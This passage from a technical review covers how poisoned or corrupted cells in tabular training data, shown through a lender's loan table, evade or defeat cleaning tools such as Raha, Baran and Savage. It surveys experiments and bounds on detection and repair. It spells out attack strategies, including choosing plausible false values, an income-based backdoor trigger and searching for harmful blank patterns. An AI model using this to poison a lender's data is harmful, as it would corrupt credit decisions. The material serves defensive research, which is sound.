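But the attacker needs a majority only within the group, and groups can be tiny. In a postal area with 12 borrowers, giving seven of them the same false city is enough if Raha misses the changes. Those seven rows are 0.014% of a table of 50,000. The five true cities are then the exceptions, and if Raha flags them, Baran is likely to replace them with the false city, completing the attack.

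Raha would have some evidence against this. If the rows for a postal area list two different cities, the check for "postal area determines city" marks the city in all 12 rows. This separates those cells from the rest of the column, and a person who labels one of the rows can say which city is right. If the attacker changes all 12 rows, the rule holds again and the check marks none of them. Outside knowledge could still help, since Raha's knowledge-base checks and Baran's pretraining on Wikipedia don't depend on the table.

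This argument is deduced from how the two tools count, not from experimental results. A few well-placed labels might lead Baran to rely less on a corrupted column, and experiments would be needed to show how often that happens.

### Counting corruption by cells or by rows

A corrector can restore a value only if the rest of the row contains enough information about it. Liu and colleagues made this precise in *On Robust Mean Estimation under Coordinate-level Corruption* (2020) for the simple task of estimating the average row of a numerical table after an attacker has altered part of it.

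Older theory measures corruption by the share ε of rows that an attacker may replace with anything. Liu and colleagues instead measure it by the share α of cells the attacker may replace, using the Hamming distance, which is the number of positions in which two rows differ. In a table with *n* columns, an attacker who changes one cell per row can reach a share α*n* of the rows. If the table has 20 columns, altering 1% of the cells can affect 20% of the rows.

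For normally distributed data, the smallest error that any method can guarantee, up to a constant factor, grows in proportion to ε for the row attacker. For the cell attacker, it grows in proportion to α*n* if the columns have no exploitable structure. Both errors are measured relative to the data's spread. Without such structure, knowing that most cells in an altered row are still true does not help estimate the average, and a good method that treats each row as a whole does about as well as possible.

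The result changes when columns depend on one another. In the structured case, each row *x* has the form

*x* = *Az*,

where *z* is a shorter list of hidden quantities and the matrix *A* turns them into the table's columns. The important number is *m_A*, the smallest number of columns whose removal would make it impossible to work out *z* from the others. Two different valid rows always differ in at least *m_A* cells, so an attacker has to change that many cells to turn one valid row into another. The unavoidable error then falls from α*n* to α*n*/*m_A*.

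Suppose a payroll table lists each person's pay per year, month and week. A nurse's row contains 31,200, 2,600 and 600. One hidden quantity determines all three numbers and can be recovered from any one of them, so *m_A* is 3. If an attacker changes the annual figure to 46,800, a corrector can use the other two to restore 31,200. If the attacker also changes the monthly figure to 3,900, two cells match the false salary and only the weekly figure is inconsistent with it. If the attacker changes all three to match, the row contains no sign of the attack.

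Liu and colleagues prove that recovery is possible in general only when the attacker has replaced fewer than *m_A*/2 cells in a row. The reason is the same as in error-correcting codes. Any two valid rows differ in at least *m_A* cells, so only one valid row, the original, can differ from the altered row in fewer than *m_A*/2. Blank cells are easier to restore because the corrector knows where they are, and it can fill in up to *m_A* − 1 of them from the other cells in the row.

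This shows when repair beats methods that treat each row as a unit. Suppose *m_A* is 10 in the earlier table with 20 columns. An attacker who can change 1% of the cells can spoil 20% of the rows by changing one cell in each, but a corrector that uses the structure can restore every row with up to four false cells. To defeat the corrector, the attacker has to change at least five cells per row, and so can spoil only 4% of the rows.

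The advantage disappears if some column varies independently of the others. Removing that column loses information that the other columns can't restore, so *m_A* is 1 and the bound returns to α*n*. The lender's income column is roughly like this, because borrowers with the same area, city and job can have very different incomes. An attacker will prefer such a column. City is somewhat better protected, because it can often be inferred from the postal area.

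Real columns seldom obey exact linear equations, and somebody has to know the relations or learn them from the altered table. Finding the nearest valid row is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. Liu and colleagues' tests on real data cover only missing cells, so evidence from real tables is still lacking for replaced values, which are the harder case.

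Hu and Reingold (2021), in *Robust Mean Estimation on Highly Incomplete Data with Arbitrary Outliers*, also show that a blank is much less harmful than a false value. They allow most cells in every row to be missing and an attacker to corrupt a share ε of the rows. They can still estimate the average with an error that doesn't grow with the number of columns, provided that each column has values in sufficiently more than ε of the rows. Blanking a suspicious cell may therefore be safer than guessing its value, at least when the aim is to estimate an average. A row still counts as corrupted if it contains a false value that nobody has flagged.

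### Predictions that hold for every repair

If the lender blanks a suspicious cell, it may not need to fill it in, because the value matters only if it could change a prediction. In *Naive Bayes Classifiers over Missing Data*, Bian, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) show how to check this for naive Bayes, a simple type of model. They call a prediction certifiably robust if it stays the same whichever values already in the table are used to fill the blanks.

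A naive Bayes classifier scores each possible outcome by taking the share of training rows with that outcome and multiplying it, for each feature, by the share of those rows that match the new case. In the clean loan table, with only city and job as features, five of the eight borrowers repaid. Two of those five live in York and two are drivers, so a new applicant who is a driver in York gets a repayment score of 5/8 × 2/5 × 2/5 = 0.1. None of the three defaulters is a driver, so the score for default is 0 and the model predicts repayment.

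If the city in row 5 is blank (the cell that the attacker changed to Hull in the earlier example), the worst case for repayment is that the missing city isn't York. The score for repayment then falls to 5/8 × 1/5 × 2/5 = 0.05. This is still higher than the score for default, so the prediction is certain, and nobody has to decide whether the missing city was York or Leeds. If the jobs of both defaulting clerks are also blank, both people could have been drivers. The score for default could then reach 3/8 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.083, so the prediction is no longer certain.

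The general test compares the lowest possible score of one outcome with the highest possible scores of all the others. There may be a huge number of ways to fill in the table, but the test uses only two extremes for each outcome, one in which every blank agrees with the new case and one in which none does. It takes about as long as training the classifier. In experiments on ten public tables with 20% to 80% of the cells missing, Bian and colleagues found that an index of counts made checking 16 cases at once much faster, and that the share of missing cells had little effect.

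The same method measures how many false values it takes to change a prediction. Bian and colleagues prove that, for a single test case, the smallest number of cells an attacker must blank to make the prediction uncertain equals the smallest number the attacker must falsify to change it. If falsifying a set of cells can change the prediction, blanking those cells leaves both outcomes possible, and if blanking a set of cells leaves both outcomes possible, some way of filling them in produces the other prediction. For the York driver, the number is three in the clean table. The attacker could change the two defaulting clerks' jobs to driver and the defaulting nurse's location to York.

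A lender can use this number without detecting any false cells. Suppose at least 100 cells in the lender's current table would have to change to flip a prediction. If an attacker has altered fewer than 100 feature cells, the clean table differs from the current one by less than that, so a model trained on it would have made the same prediction. The lender needs only an upper limit on the number of altered cells, but it may have no good way to know one.

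For a single case, the minimum number of changed cells is easy to find. The best attack either adds matches to the rival outcome or removes matches from the predicted one, always in the feature with the fewest matches, so the algorithm tries both. For several cases at once, the problem is NP-complete when the table has three or more features, because one changed cell can affect several predictions. This difficulty gives the lender little protection, because an attacker can solve each case separately and combine the changes. This may change more cells than necessary, but it still works. The lender would need the exact minimum to know how safe a set of predictions is.

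In the experiments, the attacker could often make a prediction uncertain by blanking only a small share of the cells, and Bian and colleagues conclude that naive Bayes is sensitive to data quality. Their proofs don't extend to random forests or boosted trees, which lenders are more likely to use. The method also needs numerical columns sorted into bins (the experiments used five), so a small change to an income has no effect unless it moves the value into a different bin.

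### Splitting the columns among several models

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks*, protect predictions by changing how the model is built. They divide the feature columns into separate groups, train a small model on each group, and have the models vote. A falsified column can affect only the model trained on its group, even if the attacker has changed that column in every row.

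The size of the majority determines how many columns an attacker can control without changing the result. Each model that switches from the winning answer to the runner-up reduces the gap between them by two votes, so the prediction is safe against

*r* = ⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2⌋

altered columns, where the brackets mean rounding down. (The full formula subtracts one more vote before halving if a tie would go to the runner-up.) If 21 models vote 15 to 6, the gap is nine and the prediction is safe against any changes to four columns.

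The guarantee also covers changes to the new case, and a column altered in both the training data and the new case counts only once. The backdoor with incomes ending in 77 involves only the income column, so the trigger can't change any prediction with an *r* of at least 1, however many incomes the attacker has altered, and the lender doesn't have to find any of them.

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the method on two tables. One has more than 3 million weather records with 128 features, and the model must predict a temperature to within 3°C. The other contains house prices in Ames, Iowa, with 352 features, and the prediction must be within 15% of the true price. The table below compares two settings for each. The median includes wrong predictions, which are treated as having no protection.

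| Table | Columns an attacker may control (median) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | 1 | 85.3% |
| Weather | 4 | 76.1% |
| Ames | 1 | 84.6% |
| Ames | 3 | 65.5% |

Protection against three more falsified weather columns therefore lowers accuracy by 9 percentage points, and protection against two more in the Ames data lowers it by 19. Much of this loss occurs because the small models can't combine columns from different groups. A lender's model, for example, might need to combine income and postal area to estimate whether a borrower can afford the local rents.

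The method works best when many columns carry overlapping information, so that each small model can predict well from its own share of them. Cell repair also depends on this overlap. If income is the only good predictor of default, a corrector can't repair a false income from the other columns, and the models without access to income will vote badly.

Because the guarantee is limited by the number of altered columns, it is most useful against an attacker who controls one source of data, such as the company that supplies all the income figures. An insider who can edit any cell could exceed the limit by changing one value in each of several columns. Those edits might not affect the vote, but the guarantee would no longer rule out an effect. An earlier method by Levine and Feizi, which divides the rows among the models instead of the columns, is a more natural fit for scattered changes. According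 to Hammoudeh and Lowd, row-based defences generally give guarantees only for small shares of poisoned data, such as 1% or less.

The main guarantee for split columns also assumes that the attacker does not change the outcome column. Every small model trains on the same labels, so a false entry under Default reaches all of them. Hammoudeh and Lowd cover label-changing attackers in a separate analysis.

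## Experiments with ordinary errors

Researchers have tested Raha and Baran on tables with accidental errors and on tables with errors that a program inserted at random. No one in these tests chose false values to escape detection. The results give a lender some idea of how the tools would perform against a careless attacker, whose changes would look like ordinary errors.

### How many errors Raha finds

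In 2019, Mahdavi and colleagues compared Raha with four older tools on seven tables for which they had a correct version. The table below gives Raha's mean scores over ten runs, with a labelling budget of 20 rows. The last column shows the highest F1 that a corrector could reach with Raha's flags, by restoring every flagged cell that was wrong and leaving the rest unchanged.

| Table | Rows | Wrong cells | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 of best older tool | Highest possible F1 after repair |
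|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 1,000 | 3% | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Flights | 2,376 | 30% | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Address | 94,306 | 14% | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Beers | 2,410 | 16% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Rayyan | 1,000 | 9% | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Movies | 7,390 | 6% | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| IT | 2,262 | 20% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

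Raha beat the older tools on every table. Its near-perfect scores on Beers and IT are less impressive than they look, because these are the only tables with columns in which every value is wrong, so any labelled row gives Raha an example of the error. A single such column would account for 2,410 of the roughly 4,200 wrong cells in Beers.

Hospital is closer to a poisoned table, because only 3% of its cells are wrong. Raha's flags were nearly always right, but it missed 41% of the errors. The labelling budget probably explains many of these misses. *Cleaning or Recalling?* (2026), an analysis of data cleaning with language models, counts 509 wrong cells in the table's 1,000 rows, so 20 random rows would contain about ten of them, spread over 20 columns. Many of Raha's column classifiers would therefore have no wrong value to learn from. Raha's way of choosing rows improves on a random draw,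 though, most clearly on tables with few errors.

Mahdavi and colleagues also removed one family of checks at a time. Without the rule checks, F1 on Hospital fell from 0.72 to 0.50, because that table has hundreds of functional dependencies. Without the outlier checks, F1 on Movies fell from 0.86 to 0.73. Most other removals made little difference, and F1 on Movies rose to 0.91 without the rule checks. Ordinary errors often leave more than one trace, so different families catch many of the same errors.

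Raha does somewhat better if the lender only wants to know which rows contain an error. On Hospital, its recall rose from 0.59 for cells to 0.67 for rows, and on Flights from 0.81 to 0.93. A row with three wrong cells counts as found when Raha flags any one of them. This is enough if the lender plans to delete the row, but repairing it requires finding all three.

### How many errors Baran restores

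If a tester gives Baran the location of every error, Baran's score measures correction alone. If Baran uses Raha's flags instead, the score also reflects the errors Raha missed and the correct cells it flagged. A lender who doesn't know which cells an attacker changed has to work with Raha's flags.

Raha's recall therefore limits what the two tools can achieve together. If recall is *R* and the corrector is perfect, precision is 1 and the F1 for the whole repair is

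2*R* / (1 + *R*).

For Hospital this is 0.74. Improving Baran could not raise it, and any false value that Baran fails to restore lowers the score further.

In *REIN*, a benchmark of cleaning tools, Abdelaal, Hammacher and Schöning (2023) measured the same limit by replacing flagged cells with their true values. KATARA, a detector that compares values with a knowledge base, missed 127 of the 254 errors in the text columns of Beers, so even perfect correction of the cells it flagged gave an F1 of only 0.66. With Raha's flags, Baran scored 0.98 on the same columns and perfect correction scored 0.99. Raha finds nearly every error in Beers, so telling Baran where the errors were would hardly have improved its score.

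The Beers dataset also suits Baran, whose value-based correctors work well when the wrong value still contains the right one. According to *Cleaning or Recalling?*, the errors in Beers include a state appended to a city name and a percent sign after the alcohol content.

Baran did less well on a breast cancer table with typos, blanks and outliers. Working from cells that another detector had flagged, it reached an F1 of 0.60, slightly below missForest's 0.63. MissForest fills each blank with a prediction from the other columns. When an attacker overwrites an income with an unrelated number, the error is more like the ones in this table than like a stray percent sign.

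The breast cancer table also shows why detection and correction scores need to be read together. KATARA flagged 6,843 correct cells as errors in a table of 8,400. Perfect correction still produced an F1 of 1 on the text values, because a perfect corrector leaves correct cells unchanged. A real corrector would have had thousands of chances to introduce new errors. Abdelaal and colleagues conclude that a detector's precision usually matters more for repair than its recall, and that recall becomes more important when the corrector is very good.

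### Raha against 18 other detectors

The REIN benchmark covers 14 tables, 19 detectors and 19 repair methods. The smallest table has 50 rows of data from a 3D printer, and the largest, Soccer, has 180,228 rows. Abdelaal and colleagues found only two tables, Beers and Citation, that already had suitable errors and a correct version. They used two programs to insert errors into others, including rule violations, outliers, blanks, duplicates, wrong labels, keyboard typos, random noise and swapped values. Raha, a detector that relies on a person to label rows, got its labels from the correct version of each table instead.

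| Table | Wrong cells | Raha's F1 | Best other detector's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer (parts of the table) | 27% | 0.98 | 0.93 (NADEEF) |
| Adult | 58% | 0.80 | 0.78 (ED2) |
| Water | 14% | 0.76 | 0.74 (Max Entropy) |
| Bikes | 10% | 0.72 | 0.75 (Min-k) |
| Nasa | 8% | 0.27 to 0.43 (range for learning-based tools) | 0.85 (Max Entropy, dBoost) |

NADEEF looks for data that breaks rules, and dBoost looks for outliers. ED2 and Raha learn from labelled cells. Min-k and Max Entropy combine the results of several simple detectors without learning from labels, and they worked better than the learning-based tools on the Bikes and Nasa datasets. On Nasa, the learning-based tools found nearly all the errors but also flagged many correct cells.

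Raha seems to do best on tables with many errors. When Abdelaal and colleagues varied the error rate in the Adult dataset, every detector tested improved until 2% of cells were wrong. After that, most gradually got worse while Raha held up, and on a table of energy data Raha improved as the error rate rose. This is useful for very dirty data but gives little reassurance about poisoning, where a few false cells may be enough to do harm.

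The size of the change also mattered. In the Smart Factory table, the researchers replaced 30% of the values with outliers and varied their distance from the mean. All ten detectors performed about equally when the outliers were within two standard deviations, but Raha and several others improved markedly beyond that. An income multiplied by ten would usually exceed this threshold, but one raised from 31,000 to 46,000 might not.

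Raha is also slow. On Adult, with 45,223 rows, Raha and ED2 took 35 minutes on average, dBoost 2.3 minutes and Min-k 44 seconds. On Soccer, Raha took 3.5 hours on average and stopped working when the researchers gave it half of the table. They advise against Raha for tables of more than 50,000 rows. Mahdavi and colleagues had run it on 200,000 synthetic tax records with an F1 of at least 0.96, so the number of rows can't be the only obstacle. Soccer has 44 columns, which give Raha 1,892 possible rules to test, while the tax table has 15 columns and 210 possible rules. Baran adds to the time, taking about an hour on average on Bikes, which has 17,378 rows.

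### Whether cleaner cells give better models

Abdelaal and colleagues trained classifiers, regression models and clustering methods on the dirty, repaired and correct versions of their tables. A detector's cell scores did not reliably predict model quality. KATARA flagged many correct cells, and in Bikes the repairs based on its flags left the numbers further from their correct values than before cleaning. Yet models trained on tables repaired with KATARA's flags often predicted about as well as the others. ED2 nearly matched Raha's F1 on Adult, but it flagged 118,741 correct cells, and most tables repaired from its flags had quality problems that showed in a classifier's results.

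Even when a detector finds the errors, a poor corrector can also leave the table unsuitable for training. Max Entropy found nearly all the errors in Beers, but a neural network did badly when the researchers trained it on a version whose flagged cells they had filled with simple statistics, such as the column's median or most frequent value. The network's F1 ranged from 0.37 to 0.73 across all the dirty and repaired versions of Beers, and was 0.73 with the correct table. On Citation, whose errors are duplicates and wrong labels, most classifiers performed about as well after the researchers deleted whatever the detectors had flagged as they did with the correct data. Filling the flagged cells with predicted values made the classifiers much worse.

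Classifiers tolerated errors in the feature columns fairly well, and Abdelaal and colleagues recommend simple, fast cleaning for them. Regression was more sensitive. In one task, boosted trees had a typical error of 1.54 when trained and tested on correct data, and between 1.78 and 35.9 on the other versions of the data. A lender predicting default trains a classifier, so these results suggest that accidental errors in its table would do limited harm.

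Errors chosen by an attacker can do much more damage than ordinary ones. In the REIN experiments, flipping some labels as noise lowered the F1 of a random forest from 0.93 to 0.90 on average. Alparslan's one-row attack flipped nearly all its targets in random forests, yet it would barely change an average like this. Random errors also partly cancel each other out, whereas an attacker can choose errors that do not.

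Many of the REIN comparisons also use the same version of the table for training and testing, and a dirty test set lowers the score even if the model is sound. Abdelaal and colleagues tested the effects of dirty training data and dirty test data separately for some models, and found that dirty test data did much more damage. In a poisoning attack, the training table is usually false and the later loan applications are genuine, which was the less damaging arrangement in those experiments. The relevant comparison for the lender is between models trained on different versions of the table and tested on correct data.

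### How benchmark errors differ from chosen ones

Most of the errors in these tables leave traces of the kind Raha checks for. Hospital lists real hospitals, but its errors are artificial, made by replacing one character in a value with an x. The errors in Rayyan, a table of biomedical articles, come from spreadsheet conversions. A reader can usually spot a blank, an x in the middle of a word or a percent sign after a number without knowing the true value. But the income copied from one Leeds nurse to another has the right format and agrees with the rest of its row.

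The program BART, which supplied many of the errors in REIN, creates errors by breaking rules that its user has specified. This lets the user control how many errors there are and how hard they are to repair, and ensures that a detector with the right rules can find them. The results can be unnatural. *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that BART may turn the film title "Forrest Gump" into "Forrest GumX" and its running time of "142 min" into "142 mix".

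An alternative, TableEG, is a language model with 8 billion parameters. It was trained on tables with known errors from 10 subject areas to insert errors into a clean table, find them and correct them. For example, it might replace "Forrest Gump" with "The Truman Show", a real title in the wrong row. This is much closer to what an attacker would do, because the false value is valid in itself.

Liu and colleagues compared the generated errors with real ones in two ways. On their measure of similarity between changes, TableEG scored 78%, the general language model GPT-3.5 50% and BART 49%. They calculated this measure from TableEG's own internal representations, which may favour TableEG. Their second measure covered only how the errors were distributed among the columns, with 100 being a perfect match. On Flights, TableEG scored 82, GPT-3.5 45 and BART 35.

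They then ran Raha on tables with generated errors and on the same tables with real errors. They weighted F1 by error type, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of Mahdavi and colleagues.

| Table | Raha's F1 on generated errors | Raha's F1 on real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Movies | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Company | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Marketing | 0.59 | 0.36 |

Liu and colleagues regard the two sets of scores as closely aligned, which is fair for Flights and Movies. But on Marketing the scores differ by 0.23, and on three of the four tables Raha scored lower on the real errors. Even a model trained to imitate accidental errors can therefore produce a test that is too easy. The experiment didn't score Raha on BART's errors, so it can't show how much BART's cruder method exaggerates performance.

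The Marketing table is relevant to the lender because it is a household income survey, with columns for education and employment. Raha found 31% of its real errors, and 43% of the cells it flagged contained errors. Those errors are blanks and inconsistent formats, which should be easier to notice than a plausible false income. The good results on Beers and IT therefore don't carry over to every table, even when nobody is trying to hide the errors.

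TableEG also chooses errors that resemble accidents, not values that change a model's prediction and pass Raha's checks.

### Newer cleaners

Most of the scores for Raha and Baran date from 2019 to 2023, and newer systems work differently. In *CURED*, Chandler, Jäger and colleagues (2026) demonstrate a cleaner that predicts each column from the others. For each cell, it produces a set of values that should contain the true one with a chosen probability. It treats any table value outside this set as an error and replaces it with the model's best guess.

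With the probability set to 99.9%, the cleaner found about 65% of the inserted errors and flagged less than 1% of the correct cells. Because most cells in a table are correct, even this low rate can produce many false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 cells were wrong, the cleaner would flag about 65 of them and about 65 correct cells, for a precision of 0.5. If only 10 were wrong, it would flag six or seven of them and 66 correct cells, for a precision of about 0.09. In the demonstration, the cleaner also learns from the 80% of the table that receives no errors, whereas a lender with a poisoned table has no such part that it can trust.

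Chandler and colleagues distinguish what an error looks like from where it occurs. Its location may be random, depend on the values in another column, or depend on the values in its own column. An attacker who raises the incomes of borrowers who defaulted makes errors that depend on another column. The cleaner found almost the same share of errors in all three cases, but cleaning improved the trained model by 0.7% when errors were random and by 3.5% when they depended on another column. The cleaner would miss the copied nurse's income, because it accepts values that the other columns predict.

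Other recent cleaners use large language models. Some have the model label errors directly. Others, such as Cocoon, write cleaning code and test it in a feedback loop. IterClean repeatedly detects, verifies and repairs errors. *TabClean* (2026) presents a system that writes a reusable cleaning program from labelled examples. It compares this system with Baran, Cocoon and IterClean on the Hospital, Beers and Rayyan datasets. In this comparison, Baran uses 20 labelled rows and takes 5 to 10 minutes.

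*TabClean* gives 4,765 wrong cells for Beers and *Cleaning or Recalling?* gives 565, so two scores for "Beers" may refer to different sets of errors. All three tables are also public, so a language model may have read the correct values during its training and supply them from memory. Hospital, for example, comes from a US government register, and 219 of its 509 wrong cells are in columns that identify the hospital, such as its name or address. *Cleaning or Recalling?* uses Flights and a table of tax records to test for such memorisation. Like Baran's pretraining on Wikipedia, this knowledge could help a lender correct a false city but not a false income, because incomes are private.

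## Experiments with errors chosen to do harm

No one appears to have published an experiment measuring how many deliberately falsified cells Raha, Baran or a similar cleaner can find and restore, although a fuller search of recent work on tabular poisoning might find one. The closest evidence comes from Savage, a program that searches for the most damaging errors a training table could plausibly contain. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, used it to attack eight cleaning methods and measured how much worse the trained model performed. Researchers also tested an older system, Picket, on poisoned tables, but Picket removes rows instead of repairing cells.

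### How Savage searches for damaging errors

Savage builds on the observation that errors in real tables tend to follow patterns. Zhu and colleagues examined more than 1,100 columns with blank cells in 398 public census tables. In 91% of these columns, a model could use the other columns to predict which cells were blank, with an F1 above 0.9. Benchmarks such as REIN mostly insert simpler errors, so they may miss the worst cases.

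Each corruption in Savage has a pattern, an operation and a probability. The pattern selects rows by ranges of values, such as all borrowers who defaulted and earned at most 25,000. The operation blanks a cell, flips a label or drops the row, and the probability determines how many of the selected rows it affects. Savage looks for the corruption C that minimises

Ψ(P(C(D_train)), D_test),

where D_train is the training table, P is the whole pipeline including any cleaning, D_test is a separate test set, and Ψ is the model's score on that set, such as its AUC. The user sets a budget, which is the largest share of rows that may contain an error, and can rule out patterns that seem unrealistic.

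There are far too many patterns to try them all, so Savage runs one search inside another. The outer search, a beam search, chooses which columns the pattern uses. It starts with single columns, keeps the few that do the most damage, extends each with one more column, and stops when the damage no longer increases. For each set of columns, the inner search chooses the ranges and the probability. It tries some settings at random, divides them into a more harmful and a less harmful group, and estimates how typical a new setting is of each group. It then tries the setting with the highest ratio of the more harmful group's estimate to the less harmful group's, and repeats.

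For each candidate pattern of errors, Savage corrupts the table, runs the cleaning and the training, and records the score. This requires no knowledge of how the cleaner works, so an attacker could in principle aim the same search at Raha and Baran. The search would be slow, because Raha took an average of 35 minutes per run on the Adult census table. Zhu and colleagues had a similar problem with slow cleaners. They searched for the worst columns using a fast method of filling blanks, then adjusted only the ranges and probabilities for the slower cleaners. For BoostClean and H2O, two of the cleaners they tested, this gave AUCs within 0.01 of those from a direct search. Patterns seem to transfer well between similar cleaners, but nobody has shown that they would transfer to Raha, which works quite differently.

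The attacker in these experiments knows a lot. Savage starts from the clean training table, and its search uses the same test set that Zhu and colleagues used to measure the damage. A real attacker with less information would probably do somewhat less harm.

### What cleaners do with well-chosen blanks

Four of the tested cleaners are standard imputation methods, which fill an empty cell with an estimate. Each uses a different estimate: the column's mean, its median, a value based on the most similar rows, or a prediction from the other columns (iterative imputation). The other four are automated systems. H2O combines mean imputation with rescaling, DiffPrep adapts its preparation steps to the model, BoostClean detects and repairs several kinds of error, and AutoSklearn assembles a complete pipeline.

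In the main experiments, Savage blanked cells in a single column of the training table and left the test data unchanged. With most cleaners, blanking fewer than 10% of the column's values lowered the AUC of a logistic regression by more than 0.05. At 30%, the loss exceeded 0.15 in most cases. DiffPrep and the similar-rows method performed better on a table of credit card defaults. All the methods performed better on a table of police stops, which has fewer strongly predictive columns for Savage to attack.

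The next table shows how much the choice of pattern affects the AUC of a logistic regression on Adult after Savage corrupted up to half of the training rows. The random search tried 100 random sets of columns and kept the worst. Both searches tuned the ranges and probabilities the same way.

| Cleaner | AUC, random search | AUC, Savage's search |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Median | 0.79 | 0.36 |
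| Iterative imputation | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Similar rows | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| H2O | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| DiffPrep | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| BoostClean | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| AutoSklearn | 0.75 | 0.40 |

An AUC below 0.5 is worse than chance, so in six of the eight cases the model had learned a reversed relationship. The median did slightly worse than the mean throughout. Zhu and colleagues explain that in a column of zeros and ones, an attacker can often flip the median from one value to the other, but can move the mean by at most the share of cells they blank.

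The errors were blank cells, which are easy to detect, so these cleaners had the equivalent of a detector with perfect precision and recall. The losses therefore come only from failures of correction, and improving a detector such as Raha would not reduce them.

The loan table shows how such a failure can happen. Suppose an attacker blanks the income of every borrower who defaulted and earned at most 25,000. In the clean table, those borrowers are the two clerks in rows 6 and 8.

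| Income used to fill each blank | Row 6 | Row 8 | Defaulters' average | Gap to those who repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True income | 24,000 | 22,000 | 25,667 | 10,533 |
| Average of the column | 35,333 | 35,333 | 33,889 | 2,311 |
| Average of the same city | 35,000 | 38,000 | 34,667 | 1,533 |
| Average of other defaulters | 31,000 | 31,000 | 31,000 | 5,200 |

The attacker has removed the two lowest incomes in the table, so any method that copies or averages the remaining ones will fill in values that are too high. Even the best of these methods halves the income gap between defaulters and other borrowers. Baran couldn't restore the true incomes either, because they no longer occur in the table and a blank cell has no value to transform.

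Most patterns of blanks are much less harmful than this. On a table of employees who might resign, Zhu and colleagues tried all 5,619 possible combinations of columns against H2O, each with its most damaging settings. The AUC fell by less than 0.08 in 87% of the combinations, and by 0.24 or more in only 16. A tester who picked a combination at random would almost certainly conclude that the cleaner was safe. All 16 of the worst patterns depended on both the blanked value and the outcome column, like the pattern in the loan example.

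Experts who design error patterns by hand can miss these cases too. *Shades of Null*, a benchmark of methods for filling in missing values, includes a table of 905 people, some of whom have diabetes. A model trained on the clean table had an F1 of 0.95. With blanks in up to 30% of the rows, F1 fell to 0.87 under the benchmark's own pattern and to 0.36 under Savage's. When limited to 10% of the rows, Savage blanked values for people who had diabetes despite having no family history of it and at most two pregnancies. The benchmark's patterns didn't use the outcome column.

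Blanks chosen to do harm can also undermine cleaners that rely on statistical guarantees, as CURED does with its sets of likely values. Zhu and colleagues tested a related method, prediction intervals that should contain the true outcome 95% of the time. After Savage blanked about a fifth of one training column, the standard intervals contained the true outcome 91.7% of the time, and a version designed for missing values did so 89% of the time. A cleaner that flagged values outside such intervals as errors would flag 8% to 11% of the correct values instead of the intended 5%.

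### False labels and dropped rows

Savage did more damage by flipping labels or dropping rows than by blanking the same share of rows. On the employee table, a budget of 25% lowered the AUC below 0.45 for all four automated cleaners, about the same effect as blanking 50% of rows. On the Adult table, a budget of 15% lowered the AUC below 0.6. Zhu and colleagues explain that these errors disturb the relationship between the features and the outcome more directly.

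The label experiments come closest to testing cell cleaning against deliberately chosen false values, because a flipped label is a falsified cell with a true value to restore. However, only BoostClean is meant to handle label errors. The results also include only the model's final score, so BoostClean may have missed the false labels, or found them and repaired them badly. Cell repair cannot fix dropped rows, because their cells are no longer in the table.

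Fair Sampler, a training method that selects examples so as to cope with false labels and keep the model fair, did no better. On Adult, a logistic regression's F1 fell from 0.555 with clean labels to 0.32 after Savage flipped up to 10% of them. Fair Sampler reduced the unfairness, but its F1 was only 0.20.

A lender that checked only the records of the group its model treats badly would often miss the false labels responsible. Zhu and colleagues chose 20 groups in Adult at random and compared Savage with an attack that adds mislabelled rows to the group. In more than 90% of cases, Savage lowered the group's AUC by over twice as much with the same number of label errors. One reason is that the most damaging labels to flip often belonged to people outside the group.

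### Poisoning attacks on a pipeline with a cleaner

Zhu and colleagues also ran two established poisoning attacks, Back-gradient and Gradient Cancelling, on a pipeline that included BoostClean. Both attacks decide how to edit feature values using the model's gradients, which show how its errors respond to small changes in the data. For a fair comparison, they restricted Savage to blanking cells. The table gives the AUC on Adult.

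| Model | Share of rows corrupted | Random blanks or edits | Back-gradient | Gradient Cancelling | Savage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 10% | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Logistic regression | 30% | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Logistic regression | 50% | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Neural network | 10% | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Neural network | 30% | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
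| Neural network | 50% | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.34 |

Random corruption did almost no harm, even in the worst of 100 attempts. The two poisoning attacks were weak at 10% but badly damaged the logistic regression at higher levels, so BoostClean did not make the pipeline safe. The experiment doesn't show how much BoostClean helped, because Zhu and colleagues report no run without it and no count of the falsified cells it restored. They included it to deal with missing data, and it may have left the falsified values unchanged.

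Blanks did more damage than edited values, which is surprising because an attacker who can edit a cell should be able to do at least as much harm as one who can only empty it. Zhu and colleagues think the older attacks did less damage because they choose rows at random and overlook the groups in which errors matter most. Another likely reason is that Savage tests each candidate on the whole pipeline, including the cleaner, while most poisoning methods ignore the cleaning step.

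Savage isn't designed to hide its errors. A column that is suddenly 10% blank would make most lenders suspicious, and a large fall in AUC would be obvious on clean test data. The experiments therefore show how badly correction can fail, but they don't test whether a careful attacker could avoid detection.

### Picket and the claim that error detectors fail

*Picket* (Liu, Zhou and Rekatsinas, 2020) is an early system for protecting models from corrupted tables, and it needs no human labels. It trains a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to reconstruct a hidden cell from the other cells in its row. The transformer learns which columns tend to be related and which values occur together.

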